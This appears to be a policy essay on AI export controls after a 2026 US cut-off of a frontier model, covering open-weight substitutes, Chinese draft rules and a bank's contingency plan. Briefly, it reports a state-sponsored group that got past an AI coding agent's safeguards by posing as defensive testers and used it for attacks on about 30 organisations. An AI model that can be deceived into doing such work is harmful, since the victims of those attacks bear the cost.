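If every leading American model became unavailable tomorrow, a hospital could switch to the best open-weight model, which is about as capable in general as the leading models were three months ago. For the hospital's security team, the gap would be about six months. Many hospitals would barely notice the loss in general ability, since they were doing the same work with older models in the summer. The loss would matter more to the security team because attackers keep improving. A customer that had been using a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1 would face a larger gap, because these estimates compare open-weight models only with models that anyone can buy.

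The lag also roughly limits how long a government can delay an adversary. If Washington withheld a new model from everyone abroad as soon as it was ready, a hostile state could probably download one with similar hacking ability about six months later. It might have to wait longer for one that matches a model American companies never sell to the public. The June order lasted about eighteen days, so it can't have delayed anyone by more than that.

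### Is it futile to cut off foreigners?

In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Michael Aaron Cody (2026) argues that the June order was bound to fail because similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. He points to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover and which had completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts in a British test. He accepts that Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview completed the same attack more often. This is a strong objection to restricting one company, but the government could meet it by restricting OpenAI as well.

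Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that foreign customers learn from a cut-off not to depend on American AI and turn to Chinese models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, under a licence that lets any company run it, and promised access without borders. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026.

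These examples show that customers had alternatives, but not that the order made them switch. Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so training must have started before the order. Most of the growth on OpenRouter must also have come before the order, because Graylin and Rosenwasser were writing less than three weeks after it. Price is a simpler explanation for much of that growth.

Others share their concern about trust. The Peterson Institute's *Fable of the Mythos Saga* argues that improvised American controls could help China, and CEPA writes that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely available models are already so useful to attackers that restricting Mythos achieves little. The Kimi K3 results count against this argument. Kimi K3 fully exploited none of 41 vulnerabilities,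 which makes it a poor replacement for a model that exploited 20.

#### The case for delay

Woodward and Rogoyski accept that export controls on models may eventually fail, but reply that they would fail slowly, and that a country that lost access to the best models for months would suffer real harm in the meantime. They are thinking of allies, but a supporter of the controls could say the same about an adversary, since a six-month delay is long enough to repair a lot of software.

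That argument holds only if the people doing the repairs have access to the model. A ban on all foreigners delays both a French hospital's security team and Russian military intelligence, and the hospital is more likely to obey it. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations by presenting the work as defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Attackers willing to lie about the purpose of their work would presumably also lie about their nationality.

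The futility argument is therefore right about most foreign uses of these models. Cutting off a developer in Toronto who is tidying up a payroll program achieves nothing, because a free model can do the job too. But the argument goes too far when applied to the most advanced hacking abilities, where a restriction could gain a few months, especially if allied defenders kept their access.

William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls as an under secretary of commerce, thinks neither side has a good answer. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he explains that controls that are too loose let adversaries get dangerous technology, while overly strict ones deprive American companies of the revenue they need for their next products and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. He says this has already happened with several technologies, including night-vision equipment,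 communications satellites and computer chips.

He thinks those who favour strict controls underestimate this harm, while those who favour exporting everything ignore how much will leak to China and Russia. He doubts that a technical fix like Anthropic's new classifier can settle the matter, because no fix is permanent. He would rather the United States "run faster" than its rivals. That may be good long-term advice, but it doesn't help an official who has just heard about a jailbreak and must quickly decide how to respond.

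#### The encryption precedent

Critics of the June order often compare it with American controls on encryption. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated Phil Zimmermann, the author of a popular email encryption program. The methods spread anyway through academic papers and free software. Officials moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's lighter rules in 1996 and had lifted most of the controls by 2000.

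An encryption program is small, and once someone has published it, any office computer can run it. The comparison fits open-weight models well, because anyone can copy them, but it fits Fable 5 badly, because Anthropic has never published its weights. Cody writes that a trained model is a file that can cross a border in seconds, which is true of Kimi K3 but not of Fable 5.

In 2013 the 41 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to control "intrusion software". The wording also covered tools that security testers use legitimately, and after protests the US Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule for implementing the controls. Officials had the same trouble separating defensive from offensive uses of Fable 5.

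Cody says that chips, unlike models, are heavy, come from a few factories and are much harder to smuggle in bulk. He thinks limits on chipmaking equipment have slowed China. Graylin and Rosenwasser disagree, arguing that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of chip controls. Both views could be right, because the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls.

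### A downloaded model can't be recalled, but it gets old

A developer cannot switch off a model whose weights are on the customer's own machines. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, so Moonshot could perhaps still sue a customer that broke the terms.

Moonshot can still choose not to release its next model for download. Suppose a customer downloads a model that is three months behind the best closed ones and never gets another. A year later, that model will be about fifteen months behind. The customer can add recent information by giving the model new documents to read, or train it further on their own data, but neither is likely to make up for a year of general progress.

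A website that offers the weights today may also stop offering them, and the US government could cause this even for a Chinese model. In July 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have required Americans to get a licence to use their models. Many foreign customers reach Chinese models through American cloud companies, so they could lose access too.

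Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise customers to keep the weights on their own storage and not to count on downloading them in an emergency.

### What Beijing has done about its own models

China's Ministry of Commerce held talks in mid-2026 with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both closed and open. Knobloch's *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models* cites a Reuters report based on three people familiar with the talks. Park (2026) describes a proposed tier system in which developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a form, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the government could bar the most sensitive models from release abroad. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) adds that the limits might apply only to future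 models, or never take effect.

*China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Beijing was still promoting open-source AI at a large conference in Shanghai later that July.

The government published a draft on 16 October. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. These include large models, agents and computing clusters. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, gives three tests for large models, taken from a social media account linked to state television:

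- training with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that the US used in its AI Diffusion Rule
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- capability among the top ten in the world.

Meeting any one of them appears to be enough. Models trained on what China classes as "core data" would face an export ban, and those trained on "important data" would face restrictions whatever their size.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft rules do not cover foreigners who use a model through an API, a website or an app, or technology that is already public. Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the size limit, but the rules should not affect existing copies because Moonshot has already published the model.

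A developer that wants to publish a new model above the limits would need a licence. The ministry told reporters that open-source releases would get automatic licences, granted more or less as soon as the company applies. But it also listed AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities among the technologies that China plans to restrict, and a foreign security team might want an open-weight model for that purpose.

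One part of the system, registration, is already in force. Since 16 October, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) has required companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad or license it for foreign use. They must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. Stan reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered within a week and could go on releasing open models and licensing them abroad. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and registration continues until the final list takes effect.

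For now, American and Chinese controls are almost opposites. In June the United States cut off hosted use, but its review of new models doesn't cover open weights. China's draft would set up a licence for publishing weights, without restricting hosted use. A European customer could therefore use a Chinese model to protect itself against an American cut-off. That protection depends on Beijing continuing to grant the licences automatically, and the system gives it a simple way to stop.

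### Woodward and Rogoyski's layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski advise most countries against trying to train a frontier model. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, if the run for a leading model costs $100 million today, the run for a leading model in two years would cost about $1.2 billion. Matching an existing model gets cheaper, because the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, falling to an eighth in two years. A determined country can therefore build a model as good as last year's best, but the leading developers will have better ones by then.

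They recommend combining several cheaper protections, mainly negotiated guarantees of access, local computers to run models, stored copies of open-weight models, and computing capacity shared with neighbouring countries. The aim is that a cut-off would reduce what a country can do with AI but not stop it entirely.

#### Negotiated guarantees

Of these protections, only a guarantee from Washington could preserve access to the very best models. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to ask for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions and remedies, much as they do for energy supplies. Washington has so far given allies no such binding promise. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest bargaining with things the United States needs, such as chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. Threatening to withhold the machines might get Washington's attention, but it would be the same kind of pressure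 that allies object to.

#### Local machines and a reserve of weights

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running open-weight models for a country's government and critical services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would cost a few million more. These are rough orders of magnitude, but even the highest is far below the $1 billion to $3 billion they cite for training a single leading model in late 2027.

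A large company could afford to do this too. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so at that rate 64 would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million. The 64 chips would draw about 100 kilowatts. A regional hospital would probably have to use a smaller model or share the hardware with others.

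Storing the weights costs very little by comparison. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. But a customer who is cut off can't use the file without machines to run it.

#### Shared capacity in Europe

The European Union plans to pool its capacity in "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a plan for four or five of them, with about 100,000 chips each. By November the plan had grown to seven, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That is a little over €4 billion each. Ursula von der Leyen said Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological independence.

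Britain has committed £2 billion to increase its public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and plans a £750 million national supercomputer for the same year. A group of British companies is building an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Sharing machines works best when members need them at different times, but an American cut-off would affect all members on the same day. Woodward and Rogoyski do not discuss this weakness. If ten hospitals shared machines that could handle the work of two, each would get a fifth of what it needs, so the members would have to agree in advance whose work comes first.

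Europe also has to import the chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes in which about 70 per cent of projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. Building data centres at home can therefore leave a country dependent on American chips instead of American clouds. This is still an improvement over relying on a hosted model, which stops working when the supply is cut off. Chips already installed would keep working, though Washington could slow the next expansion by withholding new ones.

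The authors also think that, for a country with little money, a pound spent on basic computer security almost certainly protects more today than a pound spent on training models. Most successful attacks still exploit old weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software.

### Would a European model be another Galileo?

For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even close allies will pay for a duplicate if one country controls something they all need.

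The Galileo precedent explains Europe's motives well. Europeans built Galileo in case they were cut off from GPS. The motive is, if anything, stronger for AI, because a cut-off happened in June 2026.

Galileo is a poorer guide to whether a European frontier model would succeed. It offered its first services only in 2016, after a long development. That delay was tolerable because a receiver that could find its position within a few metres was as useful in 2016 as in 2006. An AI model that took ten years to build would be obsolete long before anyone used it.

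Modern phones use several satellite navigation systems at once, including GPS and Galileo, so their owners would hardly notice if one disappeared. Software that can send the same request to several AI models gives a company some of the same protection, and it costs much less than developing a new model.

### A bank with one day to switch

Suppose a bank in Vienna uses a hosted American model to check 10,000 fraud alerts a day. For each alert, the model reads the customer's recent payments, writes a short summary and recommends blocking or releasing the payment. The bank's programmers also use the model to look for flaws in their software. The provider cuts off the bank's access at 6 pm on a Tuesday.

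The bank first has to make sure its software holds suspicious payments, rather than releasing them automatically, when the model does not respond. The code checks can wait a few days, but the fraud alerts can't because another 10,000 will have arrived by Wednesday evening.

How quickly the bank can replace the model depends mostly on what it did beforehand. These times are rough guesses:

| Substitute | If the bank has prepared | If it has not |
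|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same developer | Minutes | Several hours, mostly for testing |
| Model from a second hosted supplier | Under an hour | Weeks, for a contract and a data-protection review |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | A few hours | Days or weeks |
| Open-weight model on its own machines | Under an hour | Months, to buy and install them |

An older model would have been enough in June, but the bank should treat this substitute as temporary because the next order might cover all of a developer's models.

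Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries that produce frontier models, and keeping an open-weight model in reserve. In practice this means one American and one Chinese supplier. But an Austrian bank, for example, would be reluctant to send its customers' payment records to a server in China, and its regulator might object. A French supplier such as Mistral would be easier to justify, even if its model was somewhat weaker. The bank could still run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, so the records would not leave the building.

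Those machines have to be fast enough to keep up with the alerts. If each alert takes 4,000 tokens, 10,000 alerts a day take 40 million tokens, or about 460 a second. If the bank's machines can process only 300 a second, they will get through about 6,500 alerts a day and leave 3,500 for people to check. At ten minutes each, that is nearly 600 hours of work, or a full day for more than 70 employees. The bank would do better to buy more machines, or to let simple rules handle the smallest payments during an emergency.

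The bank also needs to find out how much worse the substitute is before customers complain about its mistakes. It could keep 500 old alerts with known answers and run them through both models. If the usual model gets 4 per cent wrong and the substitute 7 per cent, the switch would cause about 300 extra mistakes a day. The bank might accept that for a week but not for a year.

Small differences between models can also cause trouble. If the usual model returns "block" and the substitute returns "hold", the payment software may be unable to process the reply. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise regularly testing the switch to the substitute. The bank could run its fraud checks on the substitute for one afternoon every three months, while the usual model is still available to catch mistakes.

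The customer should run the same 500 alerts again before it switches back. Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter filter, so a customer that reconnected its old software without testing it first might have had a second interruption.
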